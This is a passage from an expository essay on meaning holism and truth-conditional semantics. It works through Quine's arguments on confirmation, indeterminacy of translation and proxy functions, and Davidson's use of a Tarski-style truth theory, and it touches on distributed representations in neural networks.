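# Holism about meaning and truth conditions, from Quine and Davidson to neural representations

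## The question and the terms it uses

Holism about meaning is the view that what a word, sentence or belief means depends on its relations to many or all of the others in the same language or mind. Truth-conditional semantics holds that to give the meaning of a sentence is, at least in large part, to give the conditions under which it is true. Both ideas have shaped the philosophy of language since the mid-twentieth century, often in the work of the same people. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we test our statements about the world against experience together, not one at a time, and many readers took this as an argument for holism about meaning. Donald Davidson, who built on Quine, proposed that a theory of truth for a language could serve as a theory of meaning for it.

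The two views are nevertheless hard to fit together. Whether a sentence is true seems to depend only on that sentence and the world, but holism makes it depend on the rest of the language as well. The same difficulty arises for brains and artificial neural networks, where a representation is often a pattern of activity across many neurons or units. It is also less clear there than with sentences what could be true or false.

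### Content, vehicle and truth

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives the example of a person who sees a cab approaching. She can step out of its way or hail it because she is in a state whose content is that a cab is approaching. The content is what the state represents, and the vehicle is the physical item that carries that content, here some activity in her brain. Egan (2013) describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers. One content can have many vehicles, as when one person writes "a cab is coming" and another shouts it.

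Some contents are neither true nor false. The content of the concept *dog* is dogs, or the property of being a dog, and merely having the concept does not commit a person to any claim. Propositional contents, such as that it is raining here now, can be true or false, and concepts contribute parts of them.

A propositional content has a truth condition, which is how the world must be for the content to be true. "The corner shop is open" is true if and only if the corner shop is open. Someone who understands the sentence knows this condition, even if they don't know whether the shop is open. The sentence's truth value is true or false depending on whether the shop is open, so they would have to check the shop to find it out.

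Representations can also be wrong, and Martínez lists this among the things any theory of them must allow for. A theory on which a state means whatever causes it would leave no room for error. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red bulb could both cause the same state in an observer. The state would then mean "a red wall, or a white wall under a red bulb", and it would be correct both times.

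The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "dog" is the set of all dogs, and "Rex is a dog" is true if Rex belongs to that set. Extensions do much to determine whether sentences are true, but they leave out part of what people ordinarily call meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with an example of Quine's. If all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension. Yet a person could easily believe the trivial sentence "all creatures with hearts have hearts" and have no opinion on the biological claim "all creatures with hearts have kidneys."

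There are two dependences here, and most of the trouble comes from letting them blur. In schematic form:

- content = *F*(system, surroundings)
- truth value = *V*(content, world)

*F* stands for whatever gives a state its content, and *V* for the comparison of that content with the facts. The system is the rest of the speaker's language or mind, or the rest of the network. Philosophers disagree about whether the surroundings belong in the first line. The usual reason for including them is a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that in place of H₂O it has a chemically different substance, XYZ, which looks and behaves the same. A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet are alike inside, and both accept the sentence "Water contains hydrogen". Block (1998), in *Holism*, treats the woman's belief as true and her double's as false. If that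 is right, the world matters in two ways. It helps to fix which substance each of them is talking about, and the make-up of that substance then determines whether her belief is true.

Philosophers call the content that the two women share *narrow*, because it depends only on what is inside them. Content that also depends on their surroundings is *wide*. Block thinks there is good reason to regard narrow content, if it exists, as holistic, and he also holds that narrow content is neither true nor false.

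### How much of the system matters

Atomism, molecularism and holism differ over how much of the system *F* draws on. Atomists hold that it draws on none of it. They think "dog" means what it does because of some tie between the word and dogs, perhaps a causal one, that would hold whatever other words the speaker had. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, accepted the consequence that a mind could have exactly one belief.

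A molecularist holds that the meaning of each expression depends on a small set of others. Block's example is "bachelor", which might mean "man who has never married". If so, someone who lacked the idea of marriage could not mean bachelor by the word, but their views on squirrels would not affect what they meant by it.

For a holist, even words that seem unrelated are connected, at least indirectly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), Henry Jackman describes how inference links "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". People also infer "is not a building" from "is a squirrel", and if such negative inferences count as links, every word is soon connected to every other. Learning physics is a less artificial example. As Block points out, "force", "mass" and "momentum" have no definitions in words that students already know, and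 students pick the terms up together while learning to solve problems with them.

Writers use the word "holism" loosely. *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* (Ludwig 1993) gives a strict definition of content holism with two conditions. A thinker who has any thought of a given kind, such as a belief, has very many thoughts of that kind, and each has its content partly because of the content of *every* other. Two people could then share one belief only if they shared all their beliefs. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held this view, though critics often seem to have something like it in mind. If "every other" is changed to "some others", he calls the resulting view molecularism.

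### The apparent conflict

With these terms the conflict can take the form of a short argument.

1. A state is true or false only if it has a settled content, because the content supplies the condition that the world either meets or fails to meet.
2. If holism is correct, what a state means depends on everything else in the system.
3. So no state has a settled content of its own.
4. So there is nothing about any single state for the world to make true or false.

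The argument as it stands does not support the step from 2 to 3. Many things depend on everything else in a system and are still definite. The solar system's centre of mass, for example, depends on where every planet is, and at any moment it lies in one place. An opponent of holism therefore has to explain why dependence on the whole is a problem for content but not for centres of mass.

Critics have offered three explanations. First, meanings may change whenever beliefs do. In Block's example, someone who accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it would not be rejecting what she once accepted. Second, if all of a person's beliefs help determine what her words mean, it may be that none of them can be false. Third, whole sentences may be unable to get their truth conditions from their parts, because people draw conclusions from "pet fish" (for instance, that it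 weighs under three ounces) that they do not draw from "pet" or from "fish".

These objections concern different features of *F*: that its output changes whenever the system changes at all, that it rules out false beliefs, and that the contents it assigns to words do not combine into the contents it should assign to sentences. A holist might be able to answer one but not another. The question is whether holism about how content depends on the system undermines the way truth value depends on content and the world. This is still open, partly because "depends on everything else in the system" covers several claims.

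### Three claims that are easily run together

A holist claim about content may be that the whole system *fixes* each content, that each content *consists in* relations to the whole system, or only that a network *stores* each content across many of its units. People often mistake one of these claims for another.

An election shows the difference between what fixes a result and what the result consists in. Every ballot counts towards the result, though ordinarily no single ballot settles it. Together the ballots fix who wins, but the winner is a person, not a relation among ballots. Thousands of voters could have voted differently without changing the winner. In the same way, all of a speaker's beliefs and inferences together might fix that "dog" applies to dogs. The content would then be just that application to dogs, and she could change many of her beliefs without changing it.

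Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, shows how easily discussion slips from the one claim to the other. He lists five things a philosopher might mean by linking a term's meaning to its conceptual role, which is its part in a person's thinking, above all in inference. The weakest is that the term has its meaning *because* it has a certain role. The next three are that the meaning supervenes on the role (there is no difference in meaning without some difference in role), that the role determines the meaning, and that the role constitutes it, which can be read in more than one way. The strongest is that the meaning *is* the role. Jackman points out that the weaker claims allow many different roles to yield one meaning, whereas on the strongest, every difference in role is a difference in meaning. To get from "everything bears on what fixes the meanings" to "any change of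 meaning changes them all", a holist has to argue separately that what fixes the meanings and the meanings themselves match one to one.

Jackman takes the standard terms for this distinction from Robert Stalnaker. A descriptive semantics assigns meanings to expressions and explains how they combine. A foundational semantics explains which facts about speakers give the expressions those meanings. Similarly, an anthropologist could describe a community's table manners and separately ask what about its members makes those their manners. A theorist can be a holist about the foundational question and an atomist about the descriptive one, which is how Jackman reads Davidson.

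Fixing what someone means also differs from finding out what they mean. An interpreter working out what a stranger means has to judge a proposed interpretation as a whole, by how well it fits all the evidence. Ludwig denies that this makes the stranger's meanings interdependent, because we also have to judge theories about comets as wholes against the evidence, and nobody concludes that comets depend on one another for being what they are.

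The claim about storage belongs to a different subject, the design of codes. An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each with a level of activity, joined by connections of varying strength. The obvious way to represent several items in such a network is to give each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They contrast it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

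| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| teapot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| rain | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ladder | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An observer who sees only that unit 1 is at 0.9 cannot tell whether the item is a dog or a teapot. If unit 1 is at 0.2, the item could be rain or a ladder. The other two units are no better by themselves, and "dog or teapot" is hardly a useful feature for a unit to represent. The observer needs the pattern across units to identify the item, although any two of the three units are enough in a code this small.

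The three numbers in a row can also serve as coordinates. Each pattern is then a point in the network's activation space, which has one dimension per unit. The closer two points are, the more alike their patterns. A pattern for *wolf* at 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 would lie 0.1 from *dog* and about 1 from *teapot*. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of units, so nobody can picture the space, but the geometry works the same way.

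Distributed storage produces something that looks like holism. In the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe, each connection helps to store many memories, so no memory has a separate place of its own. If such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, the same changes to its connections will also raise its expectation that gorillas like onions. This changes what the network in effect takes to be true of gorillas, but the definition of a distributed code has no bearing on whether it also changes what the gorilla pattern is *about*. An atomist could accept that definition and still hold that the gorilla pattern means gorillas because gorillas cause it.

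A model can also be holistic without distributed storage. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give a toy table of how often certain words occur near others in a body of text. "Dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", and the figures for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2. Grindrod and colleagues class models of this type as holistic because they represent each word through its relations to other words, though they grant that the patterns may only reflect meanings that something else has fixed. Each number in the table can still be interpreted by itself, as a count of two words occurring together. When engineers compress a large table into fewer columns, the new columns generally can't be interpreted individually. The model still represents words through their relations to other words, and only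 the way it stores them has changed.

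## Quine on evidence, meaning and reference

Quine came to holism by thinking about how people test what they believe. One of his later examples, from *Pursuit of truth* (Quine 1992), concerns a team of mineralogists who find an unfamiliar pink crystal and call it litholite. One of them has a hypothesis about its chemical composition. Combining the hypothesis with accepted chemistry, he works out that litholite should give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. Suppose they heat a piece and smell nothing. Then something they believed is false, but the test does not show what. The prediction followed from the hypothesis together with a stock of chemical theory, some common-sense assumptions and perhaps some arithmetic. Where H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the prediction:

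- H, A₁, …, Aₙ together imply O.
- O is false.
- So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic alone does not single out H. The French physicist Pierre Duhem emphasized this early in the twentieth century. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, applied it to all of a person's beliefs, from geography to mathematics and logic. Our statements about the external world, he wrote, face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". People can keep holding any statement true if they change enough of the others, even if they have to claim they were hallucinating. Equally, no statement is safe from revision. Some physicists had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, the logical law that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

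In practice, people prefer revisions that keep their theories simple and disturb as little as possible. Someone who believed there were brick houses on Elm Street but saw none there would probably give up that belief and leave physics alone. In Quine's view, mathematics seems necessary because it enters into every science and changing it would disrupt too many other beliefs, so people choose to revise something else.

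### From evidence to meaning

Philosophers call this view confirmation holism. So far it says nothing about what any statement means. To get from evidence to meaning Quine needed a further premise, and he found one in the verification theory of meaning, which many empiricists of the time accepted. On that theory, a statement's meaning is the way experience would confirm or disconfirm it. The argument is then short:

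- Evidence: no statement taken alone has a set of experiences that would confirm or disconfirm it. Only larger bodies of statements do.
- Meaning: what a statement means is the set of experiences that would confirm or disconfirm it.
- Conclusion: no statement taken alone has a meaning. Only larger bodies of statements do.

Carl Hempel had come close to this conclusion a year earlier, in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that a statement's cognitive meaning is "reflected in the totality of its logical relationships to all other statements". *Quine and Davidson on Meaning and Holism* (1998) also treats Quine's revised form of the verification theory as the link between his holism about confirmation and his holism about meaning.

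The conclusion does not follow without the premise about meaning. A scale holding two parcels shows only their total weight, but each parcel still has its own weight. Similarly, two statements may each have a truth condition even if they can be tested only together. "Litholite contains sulfur" is true if and only if litholite contains sulfur. Any test of it will rely on a thermometer and some arithmetic, but neither is part of the truth condition. A truth-conditional theorist can therefore accept Quine's account of evidence and reject his conclusion about meaning.

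Quine kept the link between meaning and evidence but applied it to science as a whole rather than to individual statements. One of the two dogmas he attacked in 1951 was reductionism, the doctrine that each meaningful statement is equivalent to some construction out of terms for immediate experience. Rudolf Carnap had tried to carry out such a reduction. For the physical world, he planned to assign qualities to points in space and time so as to make the whole picture as simple as experience allowed. Quine objected that rules for judging the whole picture do not provide a translation of any one statement in it.

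By 1992 Quine had adopted a smaller unit of empirical content. He defined the content of a set of sentences, roughly, as the observable generalizations it implies, such as "whenever litholite is heated above 180°C, there is a smell of hydrogen sulfide". A few sentences have such content on their own, but most have it only as part of a fairly large set, which he compared to a critical mass. He also relied more openly on behaviourism about language. He argued that because we all learn to speak by observing other people's behaviour and having them correct ours, there is nothing in meaning beyond what such behaviour can reveal. But the way we learn to speak does not establish this conclusion, because people might learn what a word means from behaviour even if its meaning is not a fact about behaviour, just as they learn about the past from present traces.

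### Why there is no easy stopping point

Molecularists count only a few inferences as part of a word's meaning, so they need a way to say which ones. The traditional way is to distinguish analytic sentences, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, from synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on the facts. On this view, "No bachelor is married" is analytic and "Bachelors are untidy" is synthetic, so the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is part of the word's meaning and the inference to "untidy" is not.

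Quine argued that nobody had explained the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic. We can turn it into "No bachelor is married" by replacing "unmarried man" with a synonym, but then we need to explain what makes the two expressions synonymous. A dictionary only records that people already use them that way. We could instead define synonyms as expressions we can swap without changing the truth value of any sentence. In a simple enough language, though, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would pass this test if they applied to the same things, although they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, but Quine thought that this use of "necessarily" made sense only if we already understood "analytic", the term we were trying to explain.

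If he is right, a molecularist has lost the usual reason for counting only some inferences as part of a word's meaning. She can count none of them, which is atomism, or all of them, which is holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the familiar criticism that molecularism is therefore an unstable resting point between the two.

Quine's criticism makes molecularism harder to defend, but it does not prove holism. The lack of a sharp line between hills and mountains does not make every hill a mountain. To show that all inferences count equally towards meaning, a holist needs a positive account of meaning, not just the failure of one way of separating the inferences that count from those that don't. Quine later suggested that a sentence is analytic if native speakers learn to assent to it while learning one or more of its words. He thought this did some justice to "No bachelor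 is married" and to many elementary truths of logic, though it gave no clear boundary for cases where nobody remembers or cares how they learned the words. More recent philosophers, including Paul Boghossian, David Chalmers and Gillian Russell, have been more hopeful about finding a workable distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, but it remains controversial.

### Translation with nothing to go on

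Quine also argued for scepticism about meanings with a thought experiment in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist must translate a language unrelated to any she knows, with no dictionary and no interpreter. Her only evidence is what people say and what is happening around them when they say it. Quine calls this radical translation, and in a later version he calls the language Jungle.

In Quine's example, a linguist studying an unfamiliar language hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that this is an observation sentence, Quine's term for one that speakers can accept or reject on the spot, like "It's raining". When the next rabbit appears, she asks "Gavagai?" and watches the reaction. She has to guess which gestures or sounds mean yes, but if she guesses wrong, her later work will go badly and she can try again. Once she has a stock of observation sentences, she can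 find the words for "and" and "not" by comparing when people accept compound sentences with when they accept the parts.

Most sentences are harder to translate, because people's willingness to accept them does not vary with what is in front of them. The linguist breaks these sentences into recurring pieces and pairs the pieces with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses and admits that they involve much guesswork. Together they make up a manual for translating indefinitely many sentences. She tests it in conversation and changes it when people look baffled. She also prefers translations on which people believe sensible things, a preference that Davidson would later make central to radical interpretation. But she will not make the grammar wildly complicated just to avoid attributing an odd belief to them.

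Quine thought that two careful linguists could do all this and end up with different manuals that fit everything the speakers say and do equally well. The manuals could differ over what words refer to, or over what whole sentences mean. Quine later remarked on the irony that "gavagai" had become the standard example of indeterminacy about sentences, when he had coined it to make a point about reference.

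The sentence "Gavagai" translates easily as "Lo, a rabbit", but the term "gavagai" might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. Pointing can't distinguish these, because anyone who points at one also points at the others. The linguist might point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she first needs a translation of the Jungle word for "same". If a colleague translates that word as "part of the same animal as", a yes fits his translation of "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" as well as it fits hers as "rabbit".

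The linguist would surely choose "rabbit", and Quine agreed that she should. Her maxim is that a short word is likely to name something that lasts and moves as a whole against its background. But in a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he called this maxim the linguist's "own imposition" on a matter that is objectively indeterminate. He called this general phenomenon the inscrutability of reference, and later said that "indeterminacy" would have been a better word, since there is no hidden fact to scrutinize.

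The indeterminacy of translation proper concerns whole sentences. The two manuals translate the same Jungle sentence into English sentences that English speakers would not accept as interchangeable, and compensate by translating other sentences differently. Quine could offer no real case, because nobody is likely to translate a language from scratch twice. He cites an artificial one, by Levy, based on measurement in unusual geometries. A pair of theories due to Henri Poincaré suggests how such a case might go. In one, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and bodies shrink as they move away from its centre. Every possible observation fits both. One manual might then translate a Jungle sentence as "the rod shrank" and another as "the rod stayed the same length", with matching differences in how they translate Jungle talk about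 space.

This indeterminacy matters much more for truth conditions than the indeterminacy between rabbits and rabbit parts. A rod cannot both shrink and stay the same length, so if there is no fact about which manual is right, there is no fact about which of these conditions the Jungle sentence has. But the case for sentence indeterminacy is weaker than the case for indeterminacy of reference. It depends on the claim that speakers' observable behaviour is all there is to meaning, and Quine agreed with critics who said that the thesis was a consequence of his behaviourism.

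### The proxy-function argument

Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls the proxy-function argument Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability. A proxy function pairs each object with exactly one object, its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. We then reinterpret the language without changing the wording of any sentence. A name that referred to an object now refers to that object's proxy. A predicate that was true of certain objects is now true of their proxies, and likewise for relations between objects.

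Suppose a world has three objects: Tabitha the cat, Rover the dog and Minnie the mouse. The language has one name, "Tabitha", one predicate, "is grey", and one relation, "fears". Tabitha and Minnie are grey. Tabitha fears Rover, and Minnie fears Tabitha. The function *f* maps Tabitha to Rover, Rover to Minnie, and Minnie to Tabitha.

| Expression | Original interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
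| "Tabitha" | Tabitha | Rover |
| "is grey" | Tabitha, Minnie | Rover, Tabitha |
| "fears" | (Tabitha, Rover), (Minnie, Tabitha) | (Rover, Minnie), (Tabitha, Rover) |

In each pair in the bottom row, "fears" holds from the first object to the second. The name now refers to a dog and the predicate applies to different animals, but the sentences come out as before:

| Sentence | Original interpretation | New interpretation | Truth value on both |
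|---|---|---|---|
| Tabitha is grey | Tabitha is on the list for "is grey" | Rover is on the new list | true |
| Tabitha fears Tabitha | (Tabitha, Tabitha) is not a listed pair | (Rover, Rover) is not a listed pair | false |
| Something fears Tabitha | Minnie does | Tabitha is paired with Rover | true |
| Everything is grey | Rover is the exception | Minnie is the exception | false |
| Everything grey fears something | Tabitha and Minnie both do | Rover and Tabitha both do | true |

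We have to make the changes together. If we made "Tabitha" refer to Rover but kept the old list, "Tabitha is grey" would be false, because Rover is not on that list.

The same holds for every sentence that we can build with names, predicates, identity, "not", "and", "something" and "everything", which is to say every sentence of first-order logic. The proof uses the notion of satisfaction, due to the logician Alfred Tarski. "*x* is grey" is not true or false until we say what *x* stands for. An assignment, *s*, gives each variable an object, and it satisfies the formula if the formula is true of the objects it gives. Let *fs* be the assignment that gives each variable the proxy of what *s* gave it. We want to show that, for every formula and every *s*:

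*s* satisfies the formula on the original interpretation if and only if *fs* satisfies it on the new one.

The proof is an induction that starts with the simplest formulas and works up.

1. Simple formulas. On the new interpretation each name or variable stands for the proxy of what it stood for before. An object is on the old list for "is grey" exactly when its proxy is on the new list. If two objects could share a proxy this might fail, because a grey object's proxy could also be the proxy of something that isn't grey. The same reasoning covers "fears" and identity.
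2. "Not" and "and". Whether *s* satisfies "not A" depends only on whether it satisfies A, and whether it satisfies "A and B" depends only on whether it satisfies A and B. If the claim holds for the parts, it holds for the whole.
3. "Something". *s* satisfies "something is such that A" if there is an object *d* that makes A satisfied when we let *x* stand for *d* and leave the other variables alone. If the claim holds for A, then letting *x* stand for the proxy of *d* does the same on the new interpretation. Every object in the new domain is the proxy of something, so the reasoning also works in reverse.
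4. "Everything". "Everything is A" is equivalent to "it is not the case that something is not A", so steps 2 and 3 already cover it.

A complete sentence has no free variables, so its truth value does not depend on the assignment and must be the same on both interpretations.

A proxy can be an object outside the original domain. In Quine's example, "Tabitha" is reinterpreted to refer to the whole universe minus the cat. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a university handout, does the same with "Harry is tall". "Harry" now refers to the world minus Harry, and "is tall" means "is the world minus something tall". On both interpretations, the sentence is true if Harry is tall and false if he is short. The remapping can therefore preserve the possible circumstances in which a sentence is true, as well as its actual truth value.

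Evidence cannot decide between the interpretations either. People accept "There's a rabbit" when they see rabbits, whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to the rest of the universe. According to Quine, the connections among a theory's sentences and their ties to observation are what matter, and objects are only nodes in that pattern.

This weakens one step in the argument that holism leaves nothing for the world to make true or false, the step from a lack of settled content to a lack of truth value. Proxy functions leave the contents of individual words unsettled, if reference is part of their content, but every sentence keeps its truth value. The step might still hold for the content of whole sentences. Sentence indeterminacy would test that, but remapping objects does not, because it never turns "the rod shrank" into "the rod stayed the same length".

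### Truth from within a theory

Quine did not reject the notion of truth. On his disquotational account, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To call the sentence true is to call snow white, so the word "true" cancels the quotation marks. The word is still useful when we can't repeat the sentences we want to call true. For example, someone may want to say that everything Martha said yesterday was true without remembering what she said. Logicians also need the word for claims such as "every sentence of the form 'if p then p' is true". However, within a language with ordinary logical resources, we cannot apply the disquotational rule to all of that language's sentences, because "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction.

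People use "true" in this way from inside the theory of the world they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* quotes his view that it is "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy" that we identify and describe reality. But Quine separates truth from warranted belief, so a sentence is not true just because it belongs to our theory. If chemists have excellent reasons to think that litholite contains sulfur, but it does not, then "Litholite contains sulfur" is false. Quine's 1951 claim that a surprising experience makes us redistribute truth values over our statements is best read as a claim about which statements we take to be true.

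Another remark in the 1951 paper is harder to accommodate, because it seems to deny that a sentence's truth value comes from both its content and the world. Quine thought it made no sense to divide the truth of a single statement into a part owed to language and a part owed to fact. His target was the idea that the part owed to fact is a set of confirming experiences belonging to that statement alone. The disquotational account does not require such a set. It pairs "snow is white" with a condition on snow, without specifying which experiences would show that snow meets it.

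Quine also used holism to defend the view that individual sentences are true or false. Michael Dummett had suggested that a sentence is neither if we know of no procedure for making a strong case for or against it. Quine replied that most scientific sentences have empirical content only jointly with others, so there is no good place to draw a line between sentences that can be true or false and those that cannot. He preferred to count them all as true or false, including sentences of higher set theory that no science uses.

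### Does "rabbit" refer to rabbits?

The main objection to inscrutability is that it seems to undermine itself. Quine says that "gavagai" might refer to rabbits or to rabbit parts, and to say this he needs the English word "rabbit" to refer to rabbits. But proxy functions work on English as well as on Jungle. If they show that nothing settles what a stranger's words refer to, they should show the same about Quine's words, and then he cannot state the alternatives he claims are open.

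*Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) asks whether Quine could consistently maintain that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, that we could correctly take his neighbour Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to cabbages, and that there is no relevant physical or behavioural difference between the two men. These claims would be close to contradictory if reference were a natural relation between words and things, like the relation between a footprint and a foot, because two men alike in every relevant respect would stand in different relations to rabbits.

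Quine answers that reference is not that sort of relation. We say what someone else's word refers to by matching it with a word of our own, in a way that fits how they speak and act. Several matchings may fit equally well, and it makes no sense to ask which is correct apart from a choice of translation manual. For our own language, we normally use the manual that translates each word as itself. Relative to that manual, Quine says, "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are". We could instead use a proxy function to translate English into English in a stranger way, but we don't have to.

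This removes the contradiction, since "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is then as trivial as "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". It will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Fodor did, that "rabbit" gets its meaning from a causal connection with rabbits. She takes the sentence to report a fact about the world, which might or might not also hold of Smith's word, and "whatever they are" leaves out the fact she wanted explained. She and Quine disagree about whether there is any such fact. The proxy argument alone cannot settle this, because it shows only that the truth values of sentences do not fix what their words refer to.

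## Davidson's use of a truth theory as a theory of meaning

Quine considered sentences like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" close to trivial. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) argued that a finite theory could serve as a theory of meaning for a language if it yielded one such sentence for every sentence of the language, including those nobody has yet spoken.

Davidson wanted to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. They learn a limited stock of words and ways of combining them, and these are enough to understand an unlimited number of sentences. A theory of meaning should therefore show how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words.

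### Why Davidson turned to truth

A theory of meaning needs a rule for what putting words together does, and assigning each word a thing as its meaning doesn't provide one. For "Theaetetus flies", the things assigned might be the man Theaetetus and the property of flying, but these only form a list, while the sentence makes a claim. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, points out that adding a third item, the relation of having a property, only makes the list longer.

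Davidson illustrated such a rule with the phrase "the father of". Putting it in front of any term for a person produces a term that refers to that person's father. From this rule and the fact that "Annette" refers to Annette, we can work out what "the father of Annette" refers to, what "the father of the father of Annette" refers to, and so on without end. We could add that "the father of" itself stands for some abstract object, but we don't need that object to work out what the longer phrases refer to.

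Davidson wanted rules that did the same for whole sentences. These rules might produce statements of the form "*s* means that *p*", but the logic of "means that" is difficult. We can safely replace what follows it only with a synonym, so we would already need a theory of which expressions are synonyms. Davidson also argued that if sentences were names of their meanings, all true sentences would have the same meaning. Ludwig thinks this argument fails, though he sees little reason to treat sentences as names anyway. Davidson avoided the difficulty with "means that" by replacing it with "is true if and only if", which requires only that the two sides have the same truth value.

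Tarski had already shown how to construct truth theories for formal languages. His test for them, Convention T, requires the theory to have a theorem of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*" for every sentence *s* of the language, where *p* translates *s*. A translation has the same truth value as the original, so a theory that passes the test applies "true" to all the true sentences and no others.

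Tarski defined truth by taking translation for granted. Davidson could not rely on translation in the same way, because he hoped to explain meaning by taking truth for granted instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes his revised test from 1973, in which *p* can be any sentence that is true if and only if *s* is. He admitted that he had realized only gradually how his project differed from Tarski's.

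### A small truth theory

Here is a truth theory, in English, for a tiny part of French:

- A1. "Anne" refers to Anne.
- A2. "Luc" refers to Luc.
- A3. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to is asleep.
- A4. A name followed by "chante" is true if and only if what the name refers to is singing.
- A5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
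- A6. Two sentences with "et" between them form a sentence that is true if and only if both of them are true.

From these we can derive the truth condition of "Anne dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Luc chante":

1. The whole sentence is true if and only if "Anne dort" is true and "ce n'est pas le cas que Luc chante" is true. (A6)
2. "Anne dort" is true if and only if what "Anne" refers to is asleep. (A3)
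3. "Anne dort" is true if and only if Anne is asleep. (line 2, A1)
4. "Ce n'est pas le cas que Luc chante" is true if and only if "Luc chante" is not true. (A5)
5. "Luc chante" is true if and only if what "Luc" refers to is singing. (A4)
6. "Luc chante" is true if and only if Luc is singing. (line 5, A2)
7. "Ce n'est pas le cas que Luc chante" is true if and only if Luc is not singing. (lines 4 and 6)
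8. "Anne dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Luc chante" is true if and only if Anne is asleep and Luc is not singing. (lines 1, 3 and 7)

Line 8 is the T-sentence. Its right-hand side is about Anne and Luc and no longer mentions French words or truth. The derivation shows what each word contributed, but not whether the French sentence is true, which depends on what Anne and Luc are doing.

The six axioms cover infinitely many sentences, because "et" and "ce n'est pas le cas que" can be used repeatedly to make longer ones. But the axioms work by breaking a sentence into shorter sentences, and "Someone is asleep and singing" can't be split into "Someone is asleep and someone is singing", which would be true if Anne slept while Luc sang. Its parts are more like "*x* is asleep" and "*x* is singing", which are neither true nor false until *x* stands for something. We can't simply replace *x* with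 names either, because the sleeping singer might not have a name in the language.

This is why Tarski used satisfaction, the notion behind the proof about proxy functions. As before, an assignment gives each variable an object. We write the sentence as "il y a un *x* tel que (*x* dort et *x* chante)" and add these clauses:

- An assignment satisfies "*x* dort" if and only if the object it gives to *x* is asleep, and similarly for "*x* chante".
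- An assignment satisfies "il y a un *x* tel que A" if and only if A is satisfied by at least one assignment that differs from it, if at all, only in what it gives to *x*.
- A sentence is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it.

We also restate A5 and A6 in terms of satisfaction. An assignment then satisfies our sentence if and only if we can let *x* stand for something that is both asleep and singing. It doesn't matter what the assignment originally gave to *x*, so the sentence is true if and only if something is both asleep and singing.

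Real languages are harder to fit into this form. "I am tired" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, so Davidson made truth relative to a speaker and a time. In the resulting theory, the sentence is true for a person at a time if and only if that person is tired at that time. Adjectives cause a different problem, because "Bardot is a good actress" does not mean that Bardot is good and is an actress. If we treat "good actress" as a single word, the theory will need a separate axiom for each of endlessly many phrases, such as "good mother" and "good companion to dogs". Davidson left this problem open in 1967, along with adverbs, sentences about belief, commands and questions.

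### Where holism comes in

The axioms themselves don't look holistic. Each deals with one expression, and the axiom for "dort" does not mention "chante". Holism comes in when we ask what makes an axiom correct. We can't test A3 against what French speakers say until we combine it with axioms for names. A3 is correct if it helps to produce the right truth condition for every sentence that contains "dort", but those sentences contain other words, whose axioms also have to be right.

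Frege said that a word has meaning only in the context of a sentence. Davidson added that a sentence, and therefore a word, has meaning only in the context of the language. His argument assumes that we understand a word's meaning only by abstracting it from all the sentences in which the word appears. Fodor would reject this, because he thinks a causal connection to dogs could give "dog" its meaning independently of the sentences it appears in. He could still accept a truth theory with an axiom for "dog". The formal theory is therefore compatible with holism but does not require it.

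The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* starts from holism. A holist's theory has to cover all of the language's infinitely many sentences, so creatures with limited minds can use it only if it builds those sentences from a finite stock of words.

This bears on the argument that holism leaves no sentence with a settled content of its own. In the small theory, "Luc chante" has a definite truth condition, which concerns whether Luc is singing. Other sentences help determine whether A2 and A4 are the right axioms, but they are not part of that condition. This fits well with Jackman's reading of Davidson as a holist about foundational semantics and an atomist about descriptive semantics.

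### Snow and grass

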